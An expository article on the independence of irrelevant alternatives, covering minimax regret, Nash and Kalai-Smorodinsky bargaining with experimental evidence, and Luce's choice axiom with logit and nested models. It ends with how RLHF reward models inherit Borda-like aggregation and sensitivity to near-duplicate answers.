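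Minimax regret had three main rivals. Maximin, associated with Abraham Wald, picks the option with the best worst payoff. Hurwicz's rule scores each option by averaging its best and worst payoffs, weighted by the person's optimism. The principle of insufficient reason treats all states as equally probable and picks the option with the highest average payoff. All three calculate an option's score from its own payoffs, so adding another option cannot change the order of the existing ones.

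Milnor's version of the independence requirement is called row adjunction because each option is a row in a table of payoffs. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) explain that if a rule picks X and someone adds option Z, the rule may switch to Z but not to anything else. Two of Milnor's other conditions concern the states of the world.

- Bonus invariance: adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state does not change the choice.
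- State splitting: dividing a state into two, with the same payoffs in both, does not change the choice.

The table applies the rules to the farmer's crops. Hurwicz's rule here weights the best payoff by three quarters and the worst by one quarter.

| Rule | From A and B | From A, B and C | Contraction consistency | Bonus invariance | State splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A or B | A or B | Yes | No | Yes |
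| Hurwicz's rule | A | C | Yes | No | Yes |
| Insufficient reason | A | A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | A | B | No | Yes | Yes |

Maximin fails bonus invariance because a subsidy of 1 for either crop in a wet year would break the tie between A and B. A's worst payoff would still be 0, but B's would rise to 1. Minimax regret satisfies bonus invariance because the subsidy raises the best wet-year payoff by as much as it raises each crop's payoff, so every regret stays the same.

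No rule can have a yes in all three columns if it also ranks the options and chooses from the top, ignores the labels of states and options, and never picks an option that another beats in every state. Maskin restates Milnor's theorem that only the principle of insufficient reason meets the other requirements if the state-splitting condition is dropped. The crop example shows why no rule can meet every requirement.

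Compare A with an imaginary crop that earns 3 in both wet and dry years. Subtracting 3 from both wet-year payoffs leaves A with 3 and 0 and the imaginary crop with 0 and 3, and by bonus invariance this doesn't change how they rank. Swapping the labels "wet" and "dry" now turns each crop into the other, so the rule must rank A level with a steady 3. By the same argument, B ranks level with a steady 2.5. A steady 3 is better than a steady 2.5 in every state, so A ranks above B.

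Now divide dry years into mild and severe droughts. A earns 6, 0 and 0 in the three states, and B earns 0, 5 and 5. Applying the argument to two states at a time makes A as good as earning 2 in every state and B as good as earning 3⅓ in every state, so B ranks above A. The ranking has reversed even though the crops and the weather are the same, which violates state splitting.

Chernoff reached the principle of insufficient reason with a weaker expansion condition than beta. His condition requires only that if an option is no longer chosen when the menu grows, the person chooses at least one of the new options. He later recalled delaying publication for several years because the result seemed to mean there could be no objective way of doing science.

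Giving up bonus invariance instead also has a drawback. Arrow and Hurwicz proved that a rule with a ranking, state splitting and equal treatment of labels, along with a mild dominance condition, can depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs. Suppose option A yields 100, 0 and 0 in three states, and option B yields 0, 100 and 100. Each option yields the same payoff in the second and third states, so we can merge them. This leaves 100 and 0 against 0 and 100, which tie. B also ties with option C, which yields 100, 100 and 0, since swapping the first and third states turns one into the other. By transitivity, A ties with C, even though C yields as much as A in the first and third states and more in the second. Minimax regret avoids this tie and picks C.

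Keeping other attractive conditions therefore means violating contraction consistency. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, looked for a rule with eight desirable properties. None of the usual rules has all eight. A repeated form of minimax regret does, but only in decision problems that meet certain further conditions.

### The butcher and the banquet committee

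Chernoff considered the change from A to B absurd. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, agreed, comparing it to a shopper who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. Savage also showed that an extra option can change the rule's recommendation from one existing option to another even when choosing by lottery is allowed.

But Savage did not think this was a decisive objection to the rule, because nobody he knew of claimed that it selects the best option. He regarded it as a rule of thumb for cases where the idea of a best option is impractical. A person whose idea of "best" is consistent and satisfies Savage's other principles must in effect assign probabilities to the states, and sometimes her judgments are too vague for that.

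Savage also applied the rule to groups, where the same pattern seems natural. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck after learning that goose is available. Maskin's paper similarly treats each state as a person and the payoff in that state as the person's utility. On this view, the farmer has to satisfy a wet-year self and a dry-year self. Before C is available, A gives the dry-year self 5 less than its favourite crop would. Once C is available, that gap grows to 9, while B leaves neither self more than 6 short. B is then the better compromise, even though the payoffs from A and B haven't changed.

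Klaus Nehring defended menu dependence along these lines in 2000. His theory concerns people who have suspended judgment between several ways of assigning probabilities. He argued that such a person should choose a compromise between those assignments, which need not beat each of the other options in a pairwise comparison. Contraction consistency is hard to deny if choosing means finding the best option, but a compromise depends on what each side could have had. It is debatable whether this applies to the farmer, since only one kind of year will occur and only one of her imagined selves will have to live with the result.

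A different defence appeals to the feeling of regret. If the farmer will be miserable after missing a profit of 9, she has a reason to take this into account beforehand. Bonanno notes that this assumes she will find out what she missed. In his example, three actions have these payoffs:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest regret if she learns the state | If she learns only her payoff |
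|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $10 | $2 | 20 | 5 |
| Second | $1 | $30 | $1 | 9 | 9 |
| Third | $4 | $18 | $7 | 12 | 12 |

If she will learn the state, the rule picks the second action. If she will learn only her payoff, then after taking the first action and receiving $10 she cannot tell whether the state was 1, where no action paid more, or 2, where she could have had $30. Bonanno assumes that people feel regret only when they know they could have done better, so in this case the rule picks the first action.

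There is some evidence that people anticipate regret in this way. Bonanno cites a 1996 experiment by Ritov in which people chose between two hypothetical lotteries with the same expected value. They chose the riskier one more often when they expected to learn the results of both. This supports the rule as a description of some choices, but it gives a planner little reason to use the rule for people who will never learn what the alternatives were.

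### Menus that carry information

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave an example of reasonable menu dependence in 1957. A man in an unfamiliar city enters a modest restaurant that offers salmon or steak. He doubts the cook can prepare steak well, so he orders salmon. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also serves snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, but he takes them as a sign of a good kitchen and changes his order to steak.

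Sen gives another version, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) analyse in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. A woman accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. Staying at home is an option in both cases, but she chooses it only when cocaine is added to the menu.

Bossert and Suzumura explain this by separating the items on the menu from their consequences. She likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people use cocaine. When the invitation mentions only tea, the house could be either kind. The offer of cocaine shows which kind it is, so it changes her beliefs about what accepting would lead to but not her preferences among the consequences.

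Examples like these show that contraction consistency should apply only when the person learns nothing new from the menu. They do not justify minimax regret's violation of the condition, because the farmer learns nothing about the weather from the availability of crop C.

### The last apple

Sen's other example involves no new information. A dinner guest can take nothing (x) or take the last apple in the basket (y), and out of politeness she takes nothing. If there had been a second apple (z), she would have taken y. She therefore chooses x from x and y, but y from x, y and z, which violates contraction consistency but doesn't seem irrational.

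Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that the idea of judging choices by their consistency with each other is "essentially confused". Nobody can tell whether the guest is consistent without knowing something besides her choices, such as her aims, values or norms.

Bossert and Suzumura try to reconcile this with the usual theory. They represent a norm as a list of menus, with the options it forbids choosing from each. On this account, a person is rational if she chooses the options she ranks highest among those her norms permit. The guest prefers an apple to nothing, and both of her choices fit this ranking because the norm forbids taking y when it is the only apple.

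For a given norm, this theory still excludes some behaviour. A rule against taking the last apple cannot explain why a guest takes nothing when there are two apples but takes one when there are three. But Bossert and Suzumura place almost no limits on what a norm can forbid. Without independent evidence of someone's norms, an observer could explain any choices by supposing that a norm forbids whatever the person did not choose.

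### Saving one child or two

Whether an act is morally permissible can also depend on what else the person could do. In "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton imagines a collapsing building about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child but have your arms crushed, or save both and suffer the same injury. It seems permissible to do nothing, since the sacrifice is so great. It seems wrong to save only one, since you could save the other with no further sacrifice. Together these judgments suggest that you ought to do nothing rather than save one child, which is very hard to believe.

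If the second child were not there, it would be permissible either to do nothing or to save the first child. Adding the option of saving both makes it wrong to save only one.

| Menu | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, save one | Both |
| Do nothing, save both | Both |
| Save one, save both | Save both |
| All three | Do nothing, save both |

These judgments satisfy contraction consistency, because anything permissible on the full menu is still permissible on any smaller menu that includes it. They violate beta, because doing nothing and saving one are both permissible when they are the only options, but only doing nothing remains permissible once saving both is added. They still satisfy path independence and Chernoff's weaker expansion condition, since the added option is permissible. No single ranking fits these judgments, because doing nothing would have to tie with saving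 one and with saving both, even though saving both ranks above saving one.

Under Horton's solution, a person may do nothing only if she is unwilling to make the sacrifice. If she is willing to lose her arms to save one child, she ought to save both. This avoids the conclusion that she should save neither, but whether it is wrong to save only one child still depends on whether she could also save the other.

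### Describing options more finely

A defender of consistency can reply that these examples describe the options too coarsely. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and saving the only child in danger is different from saving one and needlessly leaving another to die. The same reply applies to regret, since earning 0 when 9 was possible may feel worse than earning 0 when 5 was possible. If the two menus contain different options, the person has not changed their choice among the same options, so there is no violation.

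But this reply is always available. If every option's description includes the whole menu, no option appears on two menus, so every pattern of choices trivially satisfies contraction consistency. Hudík observes in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option remains the same from one menu to another, and have relied on intuition and modelling skill.

In 1991 John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness is a good reason to distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two, and the second child's life is a better reason to distinguish the rescues. The shopper at the butcher's has no comparable reason to distinguish chicken when there are geese from chicken when there are none. Under this restriction the condition still rules out some choices, but applying it requires judging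 which differences are worth caring about, and we can't determine that from a record of what someone chose.

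## Bargaining between two parties

Contraction consistency can also apply to an agreement between two parties. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) considered two parties, such as an employer and a trade union, who can both gain by cooperating but want different terms. Each can veto any deal. Nash asked how much each should expect to gain, and his answer depends on an axiom that later writers named independence of irrelevant alternatives.

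### Nash's axioms

Nash described a bargaining problem by the utility each agreement gives each party, and by what happens if talks fail. The utilities come from preferences between lotteries, so the zero and unit of each party's utility scale are arbitrary. Nash set both parties' utilities from failed talks to zero. Each agreement then gives a pair of gains, and S is the set of all feasible pairs. Since the parties can agree to a lottery, S contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

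Nash required four things of the agreement:

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle for one agreement if another would give both of them more.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two parties' gains leaves S unchanged, both gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in a different unit does not change the agreement.
- Independence: if the parties would choose an agreement from a set T, they also choose it from any smaller set S that contains it.

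Only one rule meets all four axioms, and it picks the agreement with the largest product of the two gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale. The product is 60, and no other exchange has a higher one. Bill keeps his box. If he had refused from the start to trade it, fewer exchanges would have been possible, but the independence axiom implies that the two would still have made this one.

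The proof takes four steps.

1. Find the point in S with the largest product, and choose the units of utility so that it becomes (1, 1). Scale invariance permits this.
2. No point in S now has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving a small chance of that point and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1.
3. Draw a square T that contains all of S, is symmetrical between the parties and has one side on the line where gains add up to 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the parties choose (1, 1) from T.
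4. S lies inside T and contains (1, 1), so by the independence axiom the parties choose (1, 1) from S too.

Only the last step uses independence. The other axioms determine the agreement for the symmetrical square but not for S, which may be very lopsided.

Nash defended the axiom by imagining that two rational people consider an agreement fair when all of T is available. If S contains that agreement, they should be willing to promise not to seek anything outside S. The promise reduces their options to S but gives neither of them a reason to want a different agreement.

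### The same name for a different condition

Nash's axiom is contraction consistency applied to a pair's joint choice. It differs from Arrow's condition, which Nash's own rule violates. The rule ranks deals by the product of the two parties' gains over a breakdown of talks. Suppose the first party would gain 2 from deal x and 1 from deal y, while the second would gain 1 from x and 3 from y. The products are 2 for x and 3 for y, so y ranks higher. Now suppose the first party becomes less averse to a breakdown, so that it values y the same as a one-in-four chance of x, with breakdown otherwise, where before it needed an even chance. Its gains become 4 and 1, the products become 4 and 3, and x ranks higher. Neither party has changed how it ranks x and y, but the rule's ranking has reversed because it depends on how strongly each party prefers the deals to a third option, the failure of talks.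 Arrow's condition forbids this dependence.

Nash numbered his axiom but did not name it, and his paper appeared in the same year as Arrow's. By 1954 Radner and Marschak were using Arrow's phrase for contraction consistency. Nydegger and Owen (1974) tested Nash's axioms in *Two-Person Bargaining* and listed this one as "Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives".

In 1959 Arrow studied a version of Nash's axiom that economists now call Arrow's choice axiom. It requires that if a menu shrinks but some of the chosen options remain, the new choice consists of exactly those options. Lahiri (1995), in *A Comment on Nashs Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Assumption for Choice Problems*, notes that this is equivalent to Nash's axiom when only one option is chosen each time.

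### When the pair has a group preference

If a person chooses from every finite menu, Arrow's choice axiom guarantees that the choices follow a ranking, as do Sen's two properties. But bargainers never face a menu of just three agreements, because they can also agree on lotteries over the three. In *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, Peters and Wakker (1991) worked out what Nash's axiom guarantees for bargainers.

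They found that a bargaining rule satisfies the axiom exactly when it maximizes some group preference between pairs of agreements, so that the group prefers the chosen agreement to every other feasible one. But this preference may contain a cycle. In one of their examples, three parties each have 1 and an extra unit can go to any of them. The rule gives the unit to the first party if only the first and third can receive it, to the third if only the third and second can, and to the second if only the second and first can.

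These choices form a cycle without violating independence. When all three parties can receive the unit, the rule picks an equal lottery among them. That lottery is not available when only two can receive the unit, so the axiom does not link the choice from the full set to the choices from the smaller ones.

When two parties bargain under an efficient rule, any cycle must involve at least four agreements. Peters and Wakker proved that there are no cycles if a small change in the feasible set never makes the agreement jump. An efficient two-party rule without such jumps satisfies Nash's axiom if and only if it maximizes some numerical function of the two utilities, as if the pair were one person. Nash's product is one such function, and the symmetry and scale axioms single it out. With three or more parties, cycles are possible even without jumps, and ruling them out requires a stronger axiom.

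### Capping one party's share

Suppose two parties divide 100 units, get nothing if they fail to agree, and value each unit equally. Nash's solution gives each 50, since 50 × 50 is the largest possible product of their shares. Now suppose a rule limits the second party to at most 50. An equal division is still possible, so Nash's solution does not change.

One objection is that the second party's claim should now be weaker. *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* recounts a version from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book, in which a party can claim more without the cap because it could in principle have received twice as much. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) quotes William Thomson's question about a party who loses options in this way: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

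Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that responds to such losses. Each party's best case is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than if talks failed. The rule chooses the efficient agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of their best cases. Without the cap, both best cases are 100, and each party gets 50. With the cap, the second party's best case falls to 50, so the first party must get twice as much as the second. The 100 units are then divided into about 67 and 33, two thirds of each party's best case.

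Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom and kept Nash's other requirements. Suppose the feasible set changes but the most the first party could get stays the same. If, for every amount the first party might receive, the second could now get at least as much as before, the axiom requires that the second not end up with less. The same holds with the parties reversed.

Nash's solution satisfies this in the case of the cap but not in general. Suppose the parties can choose among gains of (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), or lotteries over these. Nash's solution is (75, 75). If (100, 70) also becomes available, the second party can get more than before for every positive amount the first receives. Nash's solution nevertheless moves to (100, 70), because the product of the gains there is 7,000 rather than 5,625, and the second party gets 5 less. With the new option,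 the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party about 77.

A defender of Nash can reply that the second party was never going to get all 100 units, because the first party would have vetoed a deal that left it with nothing, so the cap removes only agreements that were already unrealistic. At an equal division, with or without the cap, moving one unit raises one party's gain by 2 percent and lowers the other's by 2 percent. At 67 and 33, however, returning a unit to the second party raises its gain by 3 percent and lowers the first party's by only 1.5 percent.

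Nash also supported his solution in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) by modelling the negotiation as a game in which each party pursues its own interest. In Ariel Rubinstein's later model, according to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), bargaining power comes from patience, so a party that discounts the future more heavily is in a weaker position.

This reply is strongest for predicting what two hard bargainers will sign. An arbitrator seeking a fair division might still care about what each party could have had. Nash's paper refers to both rational expectations and fair bargains, and the axiom is easier to defend for rational expectations.

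A compromise is to apply independence only when both parties' best cases shrink in the same proportion. This weaker axiom does not apply to the cap, which halves one party's best case and leaves the other's unchanged. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) uses another weak form of independence, which both Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfy, to support a bargaining version of relative utilitarianism. This rule maximizes the sum of the parties' utilities after scaling each party's best case to 1. Without the cap, every division of the full 100 units ties. With the cap, a unit for the second party counts twice as much as a unit for the first, so the rule selects 50 and 50. The cap therefore hurts the second party under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, has no effect under Nash's solution, and under relative utilitarianism breaks the tie in favor of the best division the second party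 can still get.

### What bargainers do in experiments

Nydegger and Owen tested the axioms on 60 male undergraduates, who bargained face to face in 30 pairs. Ten pairs divided a dollar freely. Another ten also divided a dollar, but one member could receive at most 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips worth two cents each to one member and one cent each to the other.

| Condition | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | What all ten pairs chose |
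|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50¢ and 50¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ |
| First member capped at 60¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ | 37.5¢ and 62.5¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ |
| Chips worth 2¢ and 1¢ | 60¢ and 30¢ | 60¢ and 30¢ | 40¢ and 40¢ |

The capped pairs behaved as the independence axiom requires, but the pairs with chips violated scale invariance, which both theories assume. A preference for equal money explains all thirty agreements. Because the cap still allowed an equal division, the experiment could not show whether people would ignore the removal of other options if they had no such obvious agreement to settle on.

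Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, found a similar result in a larger experiment. They had 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo divide 150 virtual hens in up to twelve situations, with a new partner and five minutes for each. The hens laid eggs that the participants sold for real money. In some situations, a 66 percent tax applied to one party's earnings above a limit. When the limit was high enough to leave the usual agreement untaxed, the tax had no significant effect. When the limit was lower, the taxed party's earnings fell by more than ten units. For comparison, equal division often gave each party 100 units.

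Navarro and Veszteg conclude that their data support both independence and monotonicity. The two axioms conflict only when combined with Nash's other requirements, and participants again violated one of these, scale invariance. A party whose hens laid twice as many eggs usually received fewer hens. The most common agreement was an equal division of the money, which satisfies both axioms. Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both predicted the results poorly.

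Independence holds less well when people must choose from a short list. Nydegger and Owen imagined two diners who must order the same dish. Like Savage's banquet committee, the diners may switch from one dish to another when a third becomes available, because the third makes their new choice a compromise.

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, looked for this kind of switch among 272 participants. Pairs had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three contracts, each paying the two players fixed numbers of points worth money. Each list of contracts went to 136 pairs. If every pair followed Nash's axiom, adding a third contract could not make either of the original two more popular. The table shows the clearest exceptions to this prediction.

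| Original contracts | Added contract | Contract that gained | Share of pairs before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 60) and (60, 40) | (80, 20) | (60, 40) | 46% | 55% |
| (40, 120) and (65, 55) | (120, 40) | (65, 55) | 75% | 87.5% |
| (40, 120) and (65, 55) | (55, 45) | (65, 55) | 75% | 88% |

In the first two rows, the contract that pairs chose more often became each party's second choice once the new contract was added. In the third row, the added contract is worse for both parties than (65, 55), so it should be easy to ignore. Sixteen lists were designed to produce an effect, and it came mainly from these three. When one contract gave each party 80 points and the other gave them 40 and 120, at least 97 percent of pairs chose the equal one, whatever the third contract was.

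In *What Price Compromise?*, Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006) also gave pairs three alternatives, one favouring each party and a third that looked like a reasonable compromise. Nash's axioms together exclude the compromise, but pairs agreed on it rather often. This is evidence against the axioms as a set, but it does not show that independence is the one that fails.

The experimental results are more consistent than the conclusions drawn from them suggest. Bargainers mostly ignore the addition or removal of other options when an attractive equal division is available. When there is none, some use the other options to decide what counts as a compromise.

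## Choice probabilities that ignore other options

People do not always make the same choice from the same options. A commuter may drive on some days and take the bus on others. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition on the probabilities of such choices. Economists also call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### A fixed weight for each option

Luce's ratio condition requires that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing x and y stay the same whatever other options are on the menu. If someone is three times as likely to choose tea as water when those are the only drinks, that must still be true when coffee is also available.

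This leads to a simple formula. Suppose there are finitely many options, each with some chance of being chosen from any menu that contains it. Give each option a weight equal to its probability on the full menu. On any smaller menu, the condition preserves the ratios between the remaining options, so each one's probability must be the same multiple of its weight. Probabilities add up to 1, so that multiple is 1 divided by the total weight of the options on the menu:

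probability of choosing x = weight of x / total weight of the options on the menu.

If the weights of tea, coffee and water are 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities of choosing them are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Without coffee, the probabilities are 3/4 for tea and 1/4 for water. Conversely, any set of fixed weights satisfies the condition, because the ratio of the probabilities of x and y is always the ratio of their weights.

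Economists call the formula the logit model and usually derive it from utilities. Each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, Luce's formula follows, and an option's weight is e raised to the power of its fixed part. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (*Average choice*, 2015) call it the most widely used model of choice among separate options.

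The logit model is attractive partly because it can predict demand for an option that does not exist yet, once an analyst has estimated the option's weight from features such as cost and travel time. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues used a logit model to predict that it would carry 6.3 percent of commuters, and it carried 6.2 percent.

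### Comparing the three conditions

Arrow's condition applies across different profiles of people's preferences with the options held fixed, whereas Luce's applies across different menus with tastes held fixed. Luce's condition can apply to a single person. Contraction consistency also applies across menus, but it concerns which options someone chooses rather than how often they choose each one.

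Regularity, the nearest counterpart of contraction consistency for probabilities, requires that adding an option never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Luce's condition implies regularity, because a new option increases the total weight and so reduces every other option's probability. Luce's condition also requires these probabilities to fall by the same proportion, which regularity does not.

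Maskin's example of the Republican primaries shows how demanding Luce's condition is when the probabilities describe a population. With Rubio in the race, Trump has 40 percent of the vote and Kasich 35, a ratio of 8 to 7. Without Rubio, Kasich leads by 60 to 40. Luce's condition would require Rubio's supporters to divide between the other two in that same ratio, which would give Kasich only 47 percent. Every voter in the example chooses the available candidate they rank highest in a fixed ranking, and so satisfies contraction consistency, but the population violates Luce's condition because Rubio's supporters resemble Kasich's more than Trump's.

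### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard objection to Luce's condition uses this kind of similarity. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, so the two options have equal weights. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter does not care about colour, so the blue bus must have the same weight as the red one, and the formula gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3. Adding a bus that differs only in colour therefore lowers the chance of driving from 1/2 to 1/3, and with nine colours of bus the chance would be 1/10.

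We would expect the commuter to drive half the time, as before, and to take each bus a quarter of the time. The ratio of driving to taking the red bus then rises from 1 to 2, which Luce's condition forbids. Regularity still holds, since no existing option has become more likely.

The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960. Suppose someone chooses a recording of Debussy over either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony with probability 3/5. The weights are then 3 for Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven recording. If all three recordings are available, the formula gives Debussy a probability of only 3/7, so the listener would probably choose Beethoven.

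The logit model goes wrong here because it assumes that the random parts of utility are independent. Someone who feels like taking the red bus this morning, perhaps to read on the way, will also feel like taking the blue one.

### Grouping similar options

Nested models repair this by putting similar options into groups, or nests. The model first gives the probability of each nest and then the probability of each option within it. (People don't have to decide in two steps for the model to fit their choices.) If the buses form a nest, its combined weight is

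(red^(1/λ) + blue^(1/λ))^λ,

where "red" and "blue" stand for the weights of the two buses and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different they are. At λ = 1 the weights simply add up, which is Luce's formula. As λ approaches 0, the second bus adds nothing to the weight of the first. The table gives the results when the car and both buses each have a weight of 1.

| λ | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
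|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.1 | 48.3% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Luce's condition still holds in part. Adding a bicycle in its own nest would reduce the probabilities of all three existing options by the same proportion. Adding a green bus to the bus nest would leave the ratio between the red and blue buses' probabilities unchanged, and could change only the ratio between a bus and an option outside the nest.

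The analyst has to choose the nests, and the right choice is not always as obvious as it is here. A shared taxi, for example, resembles a car in some ways and a bus in others, so it may not clearly belong in either nest.

### Testing the condition

Jerry Hausman and McFadden published a widely used test of Luce's condition in 1984. The analyst estimates the model twice, first from everyone's choices and then after removing one option along with the people who chose it. If the condition holds, the two estimates should differ only by sampling error.

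The test compares estimates of how people respond to features such as travel time, made with and without the blue bus and the people who took it. A delay to the red bus sends many riders to the blue bus but few to their cars. An estimate from all three options mixes these two responses, whereas an estimate without the blue bus reflects only the choice between the red bus and the car. Comparing the shares of the car and the red bus would not reveal the problem. If commuters choose among all three options in the expected proportions, the car has twice the red bus's share whether or not we delete the people who took the blue bus.

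For a single feature, the test divides the squared difference between the estimates by the difference between their variances. Suppose the effect of a minute's delay is −0.06 with a standard error of 0.010 in the full data, and −0.03 with a standard error of 0.016 in the reduced data. The statistic is 0.0009 / 0.000156, or about 5.8. A value above 3.84 would occur only 5 percent of the time if the condition held, so the analyst would reject the condition.

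A rejection can also mean that the model omits something important, such as income. Simon Cheng and Scott Long simulated data in 2007 and concluded that tests based on removing options are unsatisfactory for applied work, partly because they often reject the condition when it is true.

An experimenter can test the condition more directly by offering different menus and comparing the ratios, but ratios are hard to measure. If 98 of 100 people choose x and two choose y, the ratio is 49, but one person switching would change it to 99 or about 32. Ahn and colleagues note that Luce himself calculated that a reliable test would need samples of several thousand.

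Ahn and colleagues propose using averages instead, which are easier to estimate. A shop may know how much wine and cheese its customers buy on average without knowing what each person bought. Suppose we divide a menu of baskets into two groups that do not overlap. Under Luce's formula, the average purchase from the whole menu is a weighted average of the average purchases from the two groups, with each group's average weighted by the group's total weight. Ahn and colleagues prove that, if small changes in the baskets have only small effects, Luce's formula is the only one for which the overall average always lies between the two group averages. This condition is a weaker form of Plott's path independence.

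### Decoys

Regularity held in every example so far, and nested models imply it, since adding a bus can only take people away from the other options. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported experiments in which regularity failed.

Experimenters asked students to choose among products such as beers, cars and restaurants, each described by two attributes. They then added a decoy to the options. If one beer was cheaper and another was better, the decoy might be a third beer, slightly worse and more expensive than the better one. The better beer beats this decoy on both attributes, while the cheaper beer beats it only on price. Few people want the decoy, but adding it tended to increase the share who chose the better beer, a result known as the attraction effect.

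Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported a well-known example in 1992. When they offered people six dollars or an elegant Cross pen, 36 percent took the pen. They offered another group the same options plus a less attractive pen. Only 2 percent chose the second pen, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46 percent. Under Luce's formula, that share should have fallen slightly.

The same paper reported a compromise effect. People divided evenly between cameras costing $170 and $240. When a third camera at $470 was available, 57 percent chose the middle one, 22 percent the cheapest and 21 percent the most expensive. Here the third camera was a serious option, and it made the $240 camera more popular by turning it into the middle choice.

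Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, relax Luce's condition to allow for such results. In their model, each option has a fixed value, but the menu affects how precisely people choose. When people choose less precisely, the probabilities move closer together. The second pen could therefore have helped bring the Cross pen's probability closer to the money's by making the choice less precise. The paper shows that the same model follows from the assumption that avoiding mistakes takes effort, and from a theory of how the brain represents value.

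However, in this model, an option that is more popular than another on one menu is more popular on every menu that contains both. An exact tie between two cameras would have to remain when a third was added. To fit the camera experiment, we would have to suppose that the $240 camera was already slightly more popular and that adding the $470 camera made people choose much more precisely.

Later attempts to reproduce the attraction effect had mixed results. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported 38 studies in 2014. They found the effect when numbers described the options, as in the original experiments, but generally not when people saw a picture or tasted a drink. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts, and only 11 produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that one of the other two options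 is better than the decoy in every respect and do not already have a strong preference between those two.

Decoys are therefore good evidence that regularity can fail, but not that it usually fails in shops, where people can look at the products and often know what they like. The two-bus example is a more general problem for Luce's condition, because it only requires some options to be similar.

### Training language models on human comparisons

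Developers of language models use Luce's formula to turn human judgments into scores. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. The model gives each answer a score, and e raised to that score is the answer's weight in the formula. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

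The formula has one set of weights, but annotators disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores then rank answers by the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

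An answer's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. When the scores fit the data best, the formula predicts every answer's win rate correctly, because otherwise raising or lowering an answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by their actual win rates. When the comparisons are spread evenly, this is the Borda ranking.

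A formula that satisfies Luce's condition can still produce a group ranking that violates Arrow's, because under the Borda count a third answer can affect how the group ranks two others. Annotators, like voters, can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

Some developers first replace the judgments on each pair of answers with the majority's judgment. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then follow Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats.

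Near-copies also cause trouble, because a language model can express one idea in many ways. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when annotators choose from more than two answers. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one kind of answer, and the menu has two answers of that kind and one of the other. The two popular answers get 30 percent each and the other gets 40, so the formula gives the less popular kind more weight. In an experiment with simulated annotators, about 70 percent of choices favored answers from GPT-4 over those from the older GPT-3.5. A reward model trained on pairs learned this preference, but one trained on menus of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer learned to prefer GPT-3.5's answers.

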